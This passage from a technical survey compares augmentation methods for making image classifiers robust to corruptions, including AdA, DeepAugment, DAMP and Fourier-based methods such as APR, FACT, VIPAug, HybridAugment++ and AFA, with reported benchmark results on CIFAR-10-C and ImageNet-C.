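Calian and colleagues prove that idealised versions of both methods are consistent, meaning that the classifier's error on corrupted images approaches zero as the amount of training data grows. Treat each corruption as one setting of the corruption network's weights. In use, corruptions come from an unknown distribution α. In training, they come from a known distribution β. The proof needs a *coverage assumption* with two parts:

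- Any set of corruptions that has a positive probability under α also has a positive probability under β.
- No corruption that β can produce changes an image's correct label.

It also assumes two classes, and that some setting of the classifier's parameters gives the right answer every time.

A rough argument for DeepAugment starts with the classifier that minimises the training loss on unlimited data. This classifier makes no errors on corruptions from β, except on a set with probability zero. By the first part of the assumption, that set also has probability zero under α, so the classifier makes no errors on corruptions from α either.

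With limited data, the proportions of the corruptions in training matter. Suppose motion blur makes up 10% of the corruptions in use but only 0.1% of those in training. A classifier that fails on every blurred image could have an error of just 0.1% in training but would have at least 10% in use. AdA's objective avoids this problem because it counts the worst corruption for each image, however rare that corruption is. The average loss under α can't be higher than the average of these worst-case losses. This advantage holds only if the search finds the worst case, which a few rounds of gradient ascent may not do.

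Exact coverage is unrealistic, so Calian and colleagues also prove a weaker result for AdA. Suppose a share γ of images lie so close to the boundary between classes that a corruption could change their label, and a share u of real corruptions fall outside the set used in training. With unlimited data, the error is at most γ + u. For example, if 1% of images are borderline and 5% of corruptions are missing, the error is at most 6%.

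#### Can the networks imitate real corruptions?

To see how well coverage holds in practice, Calian and colleagues took 640 images from CIFAR-10-C and their clean originals. For each pair, they searched for the weight change that made the network turn the clean image x into its corrupted version x′:

maximise over δ: SSIM(c(x; φ + δ), x′) − 10⁻⁵ ‖δ‖².

After 50 steps, the average similarity was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE. EDSR imitated most corruptions better, but CAE was better on fog, frost and snow. Both had trouble with snow and brightness.

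This is weak evidence that the coverage assumption holds. EDSR has about 1.37 million weights and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, so a search tailored to one image has a lot of freedom to match it. The test also used a mild penalty on δ instead of the strict 1.5% limit. It shows that some setting of the weights can produce something like fog, but AdA may never reach it in training. Poor imitation also doesn't rule out a benefit, since training on AdA's EDSR images lowered the error on brightness from 10.1% to 7.0%.

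### AdA alone and in combination

Calian and colleagues tried AdA with four corruption networks: EDSR, CAE, VQ-VAE (an autoencoder that builds its code from a fixed list of entries), and a U-Net that they had trained to fill in missing pixels. On CIFAR-10-C, they report the average error without dividing it by a reference model's error.

| CIFAR-10-C error (Calian and colleagues) | Alone | With AugMix | With DeepAugment | With both |
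|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AdA | 29.37% | 12.26% | 11.94% | 7.99% |
| AdA, EDSR | 15.47% | 9.40% | 12.37% | 7.83% |
| AdA, U-Net | 23.11% | 12.02% | 13.09% | 8.63% |
| AdA, VQ-VAE | 26.77% | 20.85% | 26.35% | 25.17% |
| AdA, CAE | 29.15% | 20.20% | 27.98% | 20.09% |
| AdA, all four | 18.49% | 14.12% | 21.70% | 11.72% |

AdA with EDSR almost halved the error of ordinary training, but AugMix and DeepAugment each did better on their own and take less compute. That baseline was also rather weak, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%. The same paper lists another team's ordinary ResNet-50, which had a clean accuracy of 94.8% and an error of 25.8% on corrupted images.

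Adding AdA to both other methods lowered the error from 7.99% to 7.83%. The gain is too small to mean much, though Calian and colleagues present the result as a new record. Varying the limit ν around its default moved the error between 7.83% and 8.41% with no clear pattern. Clean accuracy was half a percentage point lower with AdA.

The gains on ImageNet-C are larger. To save compute, Calian and colleagues trained these networks on images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels.

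| ImageNet-C mCE (Calian and colleagues) | Alone | With AugMix | With DeepAugment | With both | Clean accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AdA | 82.40 | 77.12 | 73.04 | 70.05 | 71.6% |
| AdA, EDSR | 79.59 | 73.59 | 65.62 | 64.31 | 72.0% |
| AdA, VQ-VAE | 78.26 | 73.41 | 69.15 | 69.02 | 60.3% |
| AdA, CAE | 86.44 | 80.85 | 77.55 | 67.89 | 62.3% |
| AdA, all four | 75.03 | 72.27 | 65.54 | 62.90 | 69.3% |

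The best combination lowered the mCE from 70.05 to 62.90, but most of the improvement came from two corruptions. Plain error fell from 64% to 36% on pixelation and from 72% to 45% on JPEG compression, and these two drops make up almost three quarters of the total reduction. Error on fog rose from 37.5% to 41.0%.

Part of the JPEG gain also comes from the comparison network's unusually poor performance on JPEG images. Trained with DeepAugment and AugMix but no AdA, that network had an error of 72% on these images, compared with 56% for ordinary training in the same experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that the same combination reduced JPEG error at full resolution. Training on smaller images, or testing on larger ones, seems to have made DeepAugment work badly. At full resolution, DeepAugment and AugMix had an mCE of 53.6, well below AdA's best result. The experiments do not show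 whether AdA would improve on that.

For AdA on ImageNet, EDSR alone may be a better choice than all four networks. When combined with AugMix and DeepAugment, the EDSR-only version came within 1.4 points of the four-network version's mCE and kept almost three points more clean accuracy.

#### Weather, noise and adversarial attacks

AdA has different strengths from ordinary adversarial training, which searches over pixel values instead of weights. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 averaged 17.4% error on corrupted images, fairly close to AdA's 15.5% with EDSR.

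| CIFAR-10-C error (Calian and colleagues) | Noise types | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43% | 17% | 29% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 14% | 34% | 45% |
| AdA, EDSR | 27% | 12% | 15% |

AdA lowers the error on fog and contrast, whereas adversarial training and Gaussian noise training raise it. This is probably because AdA's images contain colour shifts over large areas as well as small-scale changes, so the classifier also trains on low-frequency changes. The comparison of average error is a little unfair to adversarial training, since Kireev and colleagues found that a much smaller perturbation limit worked best against corruptions.

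AdA also gives some protection against adversarial attacks, although it never perturbs pixels directly. When attackers could change each colour value by at most 1/255, accuracy was 72% with AdA and EDSR, 17% with ordinary training and 86% with the ℓ2 adversarial training.

### Why blurring autoencoders hurt small images

On CIFAR-10, AdA with CAE or VQ-VAE barely improved on ordinary training. Calian and colleagues suspect this is because both autoencoders remove high frequencies. An autoencoder compresses the image into a code and usually loses fine detail first, whereas EDSR keeps it. The layers that enlarge CAE's code back into an image also leave a grid-like pattern.

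Blur that looks mild in a large photograph can be severe at 32 by 32 pixels, where a cat's ear may be only three pixels wide. Consistent with this, EDSR's images had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.99 at half the usual limit on weight changes, while CAE's scores were lower and much more spread out.

The main damage is to clean accuracy, which fell from 91.2% to 75.2% with CAE. Corruptions lowered accuracy by only about four more points, compared with about 20 after ordinary training, but the classifier made many errors on clean and corrupted images alike. AdA's training procedure probably adds to the loss of clean accuracy. It updates the classifier only on distorted images, so with CAE the classifier never trains on a sharp one. DeepAugment also uses CAE but keeps the clean images in the training set, and its clean error on ImageNet was slightly lower than that of ordinary training.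 Keeping half the images clean made a similar difference in noise training. Calian and colleagues did not test whether including clean images would also help AdA.

On ImageNet, AdA with CAE alone still reduced clean accuracy from 74.9% to 56.7% and made the mCE worse. A given amount of blur may do less damage to larger images, but using them evidently doesn't solve the problem. Autoencoders were useful on ImageNet mainly in a mixture of four networks, each of which distorted only a quarter of the images.

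### What the methods cost

DeepAugment passes every training image once through each image-to-image network. Developers can do this in advance and reuse the saved images to train any number of classifiers, but they need storage for two extra copies of the training set.

AdA has to generate its images during training, because the worst distortion depends on the current classifier. Each round of the search for that distortion takes a forward and a backward pass through both the classifier and the corruption network. Ten rounds of AdA therefore take more computation than ten rounds of ordinary adversarial training, which needs only the passes through the classifier.

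Memory is also a problem because every image needs its own δ. For EDSR, each δ takes about 5.5 megabytes, so a CIFAR-10 batch of 1,024 images takes 5.6 gigabytes, plus the memory used by the search. Calian and colleagues therefore split each batch and ran the search on only eight images at a time on each processor, or one at a time for ImageNet.

### Later methods

Researchers have since used both random and learned image-to-image networks for tasks with a single source of training data. *Adversarial Consistency for Single Domain Generalization in Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) describes GIN, which resembles Noise2Net. GIN sends a scan through a shallow network with random filters and blends the output with the original in a random proportion. The paper replaces those random filters with learned ones, training two image-producing networks to make a segmentation network's predictions disagree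 while the segmentation network learns to make them agree. The method assumes that the new images differ from the original only in texture, so the correct outlines stay the same.

Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity With Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization*, likewise train a network to produce images that fool the classifier. They add a consistency loss between predictions on clean and transformed images, and combine the network with existing augmentations for variety. AdA's adversarial search also worked best alongside random augmentation.

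#### Perturbing the classifier itself

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, do without the image-to-image network and perturb the classifier's own weights during training. Their method, DAMP, starts from the observation that a change in a unit's inputs has the same effect as a suitable change in its weights. If a corruption adds εᵢ to each input xᵢ, then

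Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + εᵢ) = Σ (wᵢξᵢ)xᵢ, with ξᵢ = 1 + εᵢ/xᵢ,

as long as no xᵢ is zero. DAMP therefore multiplies every weight by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1. It splits each batch into smaller groups and draws new numbers for each, so training takes about as long as usual.

In the first layer, multiplying a weight by 1 + η has the same effect on a single weighted sum as adding speckle noise, ηxᵢ, to the pixel xᵢ. But each filter has its own random numbers and applies them at every position, so in general no single altered image could reproduce the effect on all the filters. DAMP is therefore only loosely equivalent to training on corrupted images. Multiplying the weights by random numbers worked better than adding random numbers to them, which was only slightly better than ordinary training.

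Trinh and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with DAMP and with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. DAMP lowered the average error on ImageNet-C from 61.7% to 58.6%, while clean error was almost the same (23.8% against 23.6%). It also lowered the error from 61.6% to 58.7% on ten other corruptions that other researchers had chosen for being difficult for networks trained with earlier augmentations. ASAM, an existing training method that amounts to searching for the most harmful multiplications, reached 58.9% on ImageNet-C and a lower clean error of 22.8%, but took twice as long.

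DAMP helped a small vision transformer more, cutting its error on ImageNet-C from 66.9% to 55.6%. Error on clean images also fell, from 28.7% to 23.8%, so part of that gain reflects better training in general. When the transformer was already trained with Mixup and RandAugment, which applies random image operations, DAMP lowered the error on corrupted images by only about 1.5 percentage points.

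## What does a model learn when an image's Fourier spectrum is altered?

Fourier methods distort training images without a second network. They break an image into waves, change some of them and turn the result back into an image. Most change the amplitudes, or strengths, of the waves and keep the phases, which set their positions. The phases carry most of an object's outline, so the developers expect a network trained on unreliable amplitudes to rely more on outlines and less on texture and contrast. Networks trained this way do become more robust, but it is less clear that this is the reason.

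### Amplitude-phase recombination

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, known as APR. For each training image x, the program picks another image z from the same batch and computes

APR(x, z) = F⁻¹( A(z) · e^(iP(x)) ),

where A stands for the amplitudes, P for the phases and F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform. The new image keeps the label of x, the image that supplied the phases.

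Suppose a row of four pixels, x = [0, 3, 0, 1], is given the Fourier amplitudes of another row, z = [4, 0, 0, 0], but keeps its own phases. The transform of x is 4, −2i, −4 and 2i, with amplitudes 4, 2, 4 and 2. All four amplitudes of z are 4. Combining z's amplitudes with x's phases gives 4, −4i, −4 and 4i, whose inverse transform is [0, 4, 0, 0]. The peak stays at the second pixel because the phases of x determine its position.

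The opposite exchange combines the phases of z with the amplitudes of x and gives [3, 0, 1, 0]. The main peak stays at the first pixel, as in z, but there is also a second peak, one-third as high, two pixels later, as in x. Amplitudes therefore carry part of a pattern, such as its spacing, but not its position.

The exchange multiplies each wave of x by A(z)/A(x), which is a positive number as long as A(x) is not zero. APR thus acts as a filter, like blurring or sharpening, whose strength at each frequency depends on which two images are paired. MixStyle, by contrast, multiplies all the waves in a channel by the same factor.

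Chen and colleagues call this version APR-P, for pairs. A second version, APR-S, uses AugMix's operations to augment two copies of the same image differently, then combines the amplitudes of one with the phases of the other. APR-SP uses both versions.

### Do networks follow the amplitude?

Chen and colleagues motivate APR with an image that has the phases of a revolver and the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle. People can recognise the revolver, but a network classified the image as a jigsaw puzzle. Swapping amplitudes between pairs of CIFAR-10 images also swapped the network's predictions. These are selected examples, so they show that a network can classify an image by its amplitudes even when its phases come from another class, but not how often it does.

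In a more systematic test, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two output layers on images that combined the phases of one image with the amplitudes of another. One layer predicted the class of the phase source, and the other predicted the class of the amplitude source. The final prediction was a weighted average of the two outputs. Accuracy rose with the weight given to the phase layer, especially on corrupted images.

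### Does phase alone carry content?

In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023) measured how much a network can learn from each part of the spectrum. They trained ResNet-50 networks on altered CIFAR-10 images and tested them on ordinary and corrupted ones.

| Training images (Tan and colleagues) | Label | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
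| Unaltered | own | 94.1% | 85.2% |
| Phases only, every amplitude set to 1 | own | 87.2% | 81.5% |
| Swapped amplitudes | phase image | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| Swapped amplitudes | amplitude image | 51.7% | 45.5% |
| Swapped amplitudes | both images | 92.3% | 84.9% |
| Unaltered and swapped (APR-P) | phase image | 93.8% | 87.4% |

A network trained only on images whose amplitudes came from other pictures lost just 1.4 points of clean accuracy. The phases must therefore hold most of the information about the class, and networks can easily learn from them. The revolver example probably reflects the training data more than an inability to use phase, since amplitude and phase agree in ordinary photographs and a network can classify by either.

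Amplitudes carry some content too. Labelling the swapped images by their amplitudes gave 51.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. One source of this information is colour. The zero-frequency wave has no stripes, and its amplitude in each channel records the average level of red, green or blue. A network could learn from these averages that mostly blue pictures tend to show ships or aeroplanes.

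The ordinary network's score of 85.2% on corrupted images is about ten points higher than similar networks reach on the full CIFAR-10-C in other papers, so Tan and colleagues may have used milder corruptions. Milder corruptions would also help explain why APR-P gained only two points in their experiment.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, trained networks on one PACS domain at a time, without ImageNet pretraining, and tested them on all four. Training on phase-only images gave higher accuracy than training on the originals in 10 of the 12 tests on an unfamiliar domain. Accuracy rose by 19 points when networks trained on cartoons were tested on sketches, and by 21 points when networks trained on sketches were tested on cartoons. The two exceptions were tests on photographs, where accuracy fell by 5 points after training on art and by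 12 after training on cartoons. Training on amplitude-only images lowered accuracy in 15 of the 16 tests.

Keeping only an image's phase also emphasises its edges. In natural photographs, amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency. Setting every amplitude to 1 therefore multiplies each wave by about f, which strengthens fine detail and weakens broad areas of light. Simple edge detectors have a similar effect because they take the difference between neighbouring pixels. Xu and colleagues found that phase-only images closely resemble the output of a Laplacian edge detector, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical up to scale.

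This may explain why phase-only training did well on sketches but lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by almost four points. Mummadi and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained networks on edge maps. Swapping amplitudes avoids the problem because the new amplitudes come from another photograph, in which broad patterns are also much stronger than fine ones.

### APR on corrupted images

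The CIFAR columns in the next table give the plain error rate, averaged over four network designs. The ImageNet results are for a ResNet-50, with AlexNet as the reference for mCE.

| Training (Chen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0% | 55.6% | 80.6 | 23.9% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% | 68.4 | 22.4% |
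| APR-P | 19.7% | 46.6% | 69.3 | 24.4% |
| APR-S | 12.2% | 36.8% | 70.5 | 24.5% |
| APR-SP | 10.0% | 33.9% | 65.0 | 24.4% |

APR-SP had the lowest error on all three corrupted sets, without using AugMix's consistency loss. Some of the improvement comes from the AugMix operations inside APR-S, though recombining two copies of an image seems to work better than blending them. On a Wide ResNet, APR-S had an error of 10.6% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 13.1% for AugMix's blending without the consistency loss.

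The results for individual corruptions fit the description of APR as a random filter fairly well. Reducing contrast weakens every wave by the same factor without changing the phases, and defocus and motion blur each apply one filter to the whole image. APR-P lowered the relative error from 79 to 58 on contrast, from 82 to 70 on defocus blur and from 84 to 69 on motion blur. No single filter can reproduce glass blur, which moves pixels around at random, or zoom blur, which smears the edges of a picture more than its centre. APR-P hardly changed the error on these two, from 90 to 89 on glass blur and from 80 to 81 on zoom blur.

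APR-P lowered the average relative error on the three noise types from 80 to 67, although noise is not a filter either. Some random pairings greatly strengthen the weak, fine waves in an image, which may leave a noise-like grain.

Adding APR-SP to DeepAugment, a network-perturbation method, lowered the mCE from 63.1 to 57.5 and left clean error almost unchanged (26.4% against 26.3%). Training with APR-SP also made a network better at telling CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, raising the average score from 88.1 to 94.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. Chen and colleagues explain that unfamiliar objects often have amplitudes like those of a known class, which makes an ordinary network overconfident.

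### Amplitudes from new domains

#### Fourier domain adaptation

In domain adaptation, developers have labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from the place where the model will work. Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA*, made the labelled images look more like the unlabelled ones by exchanging only the lowest frequencies:

x′ = F⁻¹( [M·A(t) + (1 − M)·A(s)] · e^(iP(s)) ),

where s is the labelled source image, t is a random image from the target domain, and M is a mask that equals 1 in a small central block of frequencies and 0 elsewhere. A setting β determines the size of the block, which spans 2β of the spectrum's width and height. At β = 0.09 it contains about 3% of the frequencies. These waves carry broad differences in lighting and camera response. Larger blocks bring the image closer to the target domain but leave visible artifacts, so Yang and Soatto kept β at 0.15 or below.

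*FDA: Fourier Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* trained a segmentation network on about 25,000 labelled scenes from *Grand Theft Auto V*, replacing the low-frequency amplitudes of each with those of a Cityscapes photograph. The network beat Cycada, which trains a separate network to translate images between the domains, by 4.54% in mIoU on Cityscapes. Networks trained with β, which sets the size of the replaced frequency region, at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 had similar overall scores but did best on different classes. Averaging their predictions improved the score by 3.9% relative to the best single network.

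#### FACT

FDA needs images from the target domain. In domain generalization there are none, so Xu and colleagues mix amplitudes among the training domains:

Â(x) = (1 − λ)A(x) + λA(z), with λ drawn evenly from 0 to η.

The program combines Â(x) with the phases of x. For PACS, η is 1, so λ can range from 0, which leaves the amplitudes unchanged, to 1, which replaces them. The full method, FACT, also uses a "teacher" network whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the main network's past parameters. FACT trains the main network so that its prediction for the mixed image matches the teacher's prediction for the original, and its prediction for the original matches the teacher's for the mixed image.

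With a ResNet-18 on PACS, average accuracy on the unseen domain was 79.9% after ordinary training, 83.4% with amplitude mixing, 82.7% with the teacher alone and 84.5% with both. Most of the gain from mixing came from sketches (69.5% to 77.4%) and art (77.6% to 83.9%). The pattern resembles MixStyle's, which makes sense because the channel means and standard deviations that MixStyle mixes depend only on the channels' Fourier amplitudes.

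Mixing amplitudes worked slightly better than swapping them. Swapping all the amplitudes gave 82.8%, and swapping only a small block of low frequencies, as in FDA, gave 82.3%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a full swap is too drastic, while a partial swap lets the network rely on the unchanged amplitudes.

They also offer a mathematical reason why mixing should shift a network towards phase. Let h(g(X)) be the features that the network computes from an altered image, h̄ their average over alterations, and W the weights of the final layer. Then

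E[ L ] ≈ L(Wᵀh̄, Y) + ½ E[ ΔᵀHΔ ], with Δ = Wᵀ(h̄ − h(g(X))),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the class scores. The last term is large when W gives weight to features that vary a lot under the alterations, so training reduces those weights. This is the same logic by which noise training reduces the weight on fine detail. The argument assumes that some features depend on phase and others on amplitude. In a real network, most features probably depend on both.

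*Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023), which proposes a competing method, later tested both FACT and amplitude mixing on its own, with much less favourable results. Neither improved much on ordinary training, even when combined with weight averaging, which averages a network's parameters over many points in training. The teacher raised accuracy on average but slightly lowered it on two of the datasets. As with MixStyle, part of the gain on PACS may come from a weak baseline.

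### Varying the phase as well

Real corruptions change phases too. Suppose a corruption adds a wave of amplitude N to an image wave of the same frequency and amplitude A. If N is smaller than A, the phase can move by at most arcsin(N/A), which is less than 6 degrees when N is a tenth of A. If N is larger than A, the phase can end up anywhere, so the weakest waves in the image lose their phases first.

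Lee, Lee and Myung (2023), in *Domain Generalization with Vital Phase Augmentation*, use this difference between strong and weak waves in a method called VIPAug. The program divides the spectrum into blocks of two by two frequencies. In each block, it labels the phase of the strongest wave "vital" and the other three "non-vital". It then changes the image in several ways:

- It replaces the amplitudes, as in APR-SP.
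- In some training steps, it replaces non-vital phases with those of a fractal, a computer-generated pattern with detail at every scale. At low frequencies it also keeps the second-strongest wave's phase in each block.
- It adds small random numbers to all the phases, with a larger spread for the non-vital ones.

On ImageNet, VIPAug lowered a ResNet-50's mCE to 65.8, with a clean error of 24.1%. The same paper reports 67.4 and 24.4% for APR-SP. The gains on the CIFAR sets were only 0.3 points each. On ImageNet-100, the mCE was 65.4 with APR-SP, 63.2 with VIPAug and 60.9 with PRIME, which uses random filters, warps and colour changes. Using VIPAug and PRIME together gave an mCE of 55.4.

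The best evidence for the distinction between vital and non-vital phases is an experiment that reversed how they were treated. Protecting one of the weaker waves and disturbing the strongest raised the mCE on ImageNet-100 from 63.2 to 68.2, which is worse than leaving the phases unchanged. Disturbing all the phases equally gave 64.9 or 66.1, depending on the strength of the disturbance.

The benefit of the small random changes is harder to explain. On ImageNet, their standard deviation for non-vital phases is 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees. A shift of that size alters a wave by half a percent of its amplitude, far less than most corruptions do. Yet combining these changes with the amplitude swap, without fractals, gave an mCE of 63.4, almost as good as the full method.

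The type of Fourier transform also matters. VIPAug transforms the three colour channels together, so each wave also describes how the colours vary relative to one another. Transforming each channel separately raised the error on CIFAR-100-C by 2.3 points, several times VIPAug's improvement over APR-SP.

#### A comparison from 2026

In their experiments on interleaved noise, Wiemann and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 with VIPAug gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. Clean error was 28.7% with VIPAug and 25.8% without it, mCE was 89.7 against 89.1, and ImageNet-R error was 66.0% against 63.2%. With a vision transformer, the two methods performed about equally well.

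The two papers disagree most on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues report that VIPAug lowered the error on corrupted images from 51.3% to 31.2%, while Wiemann and colleagues found almost no change (52.6% to 52.4%), although they also trained from scratch. Different networks can hardly explain a 20-point gap. Wiemann and colleagues describe VIPAug as shifting phases during training, so they may have left out its amplitude swap and image operations. If so, their result suggests that changing phases does little by itself.

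### Exchanging fine detail

APR changes amplitudes at every frequency. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023), in *HybridAugment++*, start from the observation that networks rely on fine detail more than people do. Their simpler method, HybridAugment, gives each image the fine detail of another:

HA(x, z) = blur(x) + (z − blur(z)).

Blurring keeps mostly low frequencies, and subtracting the blurred copy of z from z leaves mostly high ones. The combined image takes the label of x. When Yucel and colleagues used the label of z instead, accuracy dropped severely. A second version, as in APR, combines two augmented copies of a single image.

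The exchange changes the image less than this description suggests. The blur covers three by three pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5, so along each row a pixel keeps 79% of its own value and takes about 11% of each neighbour's. Even the finest vertical stripes, which alternate from one pixel to the next, keep 57% of their strength (0.787 − 0.213). The new image therefore contains more of its own fine detail than of the other picture's.

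HybridAugment++ adds an amplitude swap with a third image y:

HA++(x, y, z) = APR(blur(x), y) + (z − blur(z)).

The altered image has the phases of the blurred x, the amplitudes of y and some of the fine detail of z. The model trains on both the original and the altered images.

| Mean over five networks (Yucel and colleagues) | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3% | 54.7% |
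| APR, pairs | 19.1% | 47.0% |
| HybridAugment, pairs | 18.3% | 44.0% |
| HybridAugment++, pairs | 14.5% | 40.7% |
| APR, both versions | 9.8% | 33.4% |
| HybridAugment, both versions | 10.4% | 34.0% |
| HybridAugment++, both versions | 8.9% | 31.5% |

HybridAugment, which exchanges some fine detail between pairs of images, works slightly better than APR, which exchanges all their amplitudes. This casts some doubt on the explanation that APR helps because networks learn to follow phase, since HybridAugment disturbs the phases of fine detail and leaves each image's low-frequency amplitudes reliable. However, both methods make fine detail less reliable, and combining them helped further.

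On ImageNet, HybridAugment++ lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 to 67.3, with a clean error of 23.7%. A stronger blur lowered the mCE to 65.8 but raised clean error to 25.5%. It also brought back the trade-off seen with noise training. Relative error fell from 85 to 75 on glass blur and from 69 to 62 on defocus blur, but rose from 58 to 63 on fog and from 63 to 68 on contrast.

Yucel and colleagues also added HybridAugment++ to DeepAugment, which lowered the mCE from 62.0 to 58.9. Adding AugMix as well lowered it to 56.4, but Hendrycks and colleagues had reported 53.6 for DeepAugment and AugMix without HybridAugment++. The two groups probably ran their tests differently, but these results don't show that HybridAugment++ improves on that combination. It did help a Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, whose mCE fell from 59.5 to 54.8 while clean accuracy dropped by 0.6 points.

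### Adding single waves

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, leave the image's own spectrum in place and add to it. Their method, Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), puts one random wave on each colour channel c:

x′_c = clip( x_c + σ_c · U_c ).

The wave U_c is a set of stripes with random spacing and direction, scaled to length 1. The program draws its strength σ_c from an exponential distribution, so weak waves are more common than strong ones. On a channel of 224 by 224 pixels, a strength of 10 changes a typical pixel by about 4.5% of the brightness range. Adding a wave takes very little computation because it needs no Fourier transform of the image.

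The striped images look unnatural, and their feature statistics differ from those of photographs. This causes trouble in batch normalization, a layer that rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation over the whole batch. AFA therefore gives the network two copies of these layers, one for ordinary or conventionally augmented images and one for striped images. All the other weights are shared. Training minimises the average of the two losses:

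½ [ L(f(X), Y) + L(f_aux(X′), Y) ],

where f_aux is the network with the second set of normalization layers.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet (Vaish and colleagues) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 39.2% | 76.7 |
| AFA | 76.5% | 46.2% | 68.0 |
| APR-SP | 71.9% | 42.9% | 72.7 |
| APR-SP and AFA | 74.4% | 47.6% | 66.7 |
| PRIME | 72.1% | 49.2% | 64.9 |
| PRIME and AFA | 74.5% | 53.9% | 59.2 |

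AFA improved accuracy on corrupted images when combined with each augmentation in the table, and it also raised clean accuracy. With PRIME and other image augmentations, its benefit grew with the severity of the corruption. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where adding AFA to PRIME raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images only from 89.8% to 90.6%.

AFA's random waves also worked about as well as AugMax's search for the combination of image operations that most raises the loss. With AugMix and its consistency loss, a ResNet-18 reached 36.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C with AFA and 36.5% with AugMax. AFA takes about twice the computation of ordinary training, while AugMax takes about eight times as much.

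#### Is the separate component necessary?

Vaish and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on striped images without the second set of layers. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 72.3%, whereas full AFA kept it at 77.9%. On ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.0 for full AFA.

They credit the separate component, but the simpler version also seems to have trained only on striped images, while full AFA trains on images with and without stripes. In noise training, keeping half the images clean made a large difference without any change to the network. Results from a compact convolutional transformer suggest that the mix of images is at least part of the explanation. That network has no batch normalization and so needs no second set of layers, but AFA still raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 43.9% to 51.9% and its clean accuracy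 from 76.4% to 76.9%.

#### What the heat maps show

Fourier heat maps show that ordinary ResNet-18 networks make many errors when waves of low or medium-high frequency are added to images. PRIME and TrivialAugment only partly reduce this weakness. Adding AFA reduces the errors, especially at medium-high frequencies.

This is weak evidence of broader robustness, because AFA trains on almost the same change that a heat map tests. Yin and colleagues' experiment with fog noise had already shown that a network can have a better heat map but do worse on a real corruption. The gains on ImageNet-C are more convincing, since none of its 15 corruptions adds regular stripes.

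### How the methods compare on ImageNet-C

Each new method beats APR-SP in its own paper, but APR-SP's score varies between papers. All these results are for a ResNet-50, with AlexNet as the reference.

| Source | Ordinary training | APR-SP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 80.6 | 65.0 | |
| Lee and colleagues | 80.6 | 67.4 | 65.8 (VIPAug) |
| Yucel and colleagues | 80.6 | 68.9 | 67.3 (HybridAugment++) |
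| Vaish and colleagues | 76.7 | 72.7 | 68.0 (AFA) |

None of the three new methods has a lower mCE than Chen and colleagues reported for APR-SP. APR-SP's improvement over ordinary training ranges from 4.0 to 15.6 points across comparisons. Vaish and colleagues, who found the smallest improvement, may not have found good settings for APR-SP, because their network also lost almost four points of clean accuracy, compared with half a point in the original paper. The differences of one or two points between APR-SP, VIPAug and HybridAugment++ are too small to rank them. The evidence that AFA improves other augmentations, including APR-SP, is stronger because Vaish and colleagues tested each pair under the same conditions.

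### Robust to filtered images, fragile inside

In an August 2026 study of medical image segmentation, *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation*, Fourier augmentation did not make networks' internal features less dependent on fine detail. Kashyap (2026) trained networks to outline polyps in 612 frames from colonoscopy videos, then removed high frequencies from either the input image or the feature maps throughout the network and measured the change in the Dice score. This score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas.

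In VM-UNet, a network that reads an image as a sequence of patches, filtering the input lowered the Dice score by 6.2% without Fourier augmentation and by 1.1% after training with it. Filtering the feature maps lowered the score by 73.2%, with or without the augmentation. The network had learned to tolerate blurred images but still depended just as much on the fine spatial patterns in its features.

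The two kinds of filtering differ in severity, even at the same nominal strength. Filtering the features removes detail repeatedly as the image passes through the network. When Kashyap filtered only one stage of VM-UNet at a time, the Dice score fell by at most 0.19. Also, no real corruption filters a network's features directly, so this fragility need not cause errors in use.

The result also depends heavily on the data. On a set of skin lesion images, filtering the features lowered VM-UNet's score by only 10.3%, perhaps because lesions are easier to outline from coarse patterns. Kashyap trained each network once and tested the augmentation on only one network design, so the finding may not extend to image classifiers. Still, it shows that a network's tolerance of filtered input is poor evidence of which frequencies it uses internally.

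## Why can a few random filters, warps and colour changes cover many corruptions?

Fourier methods such as APR randomly filter an image by replacing its Fourier amplitudes with those of another image. PRIME (Modas et al.) draws random filters directly and combines them with random warps and colour changes. Its name stands for "primitives of maximum entropy", and the primitives are these three basic transformations. PRIME doesn't need a second image, an image-to-image network or a search for harmful changes.

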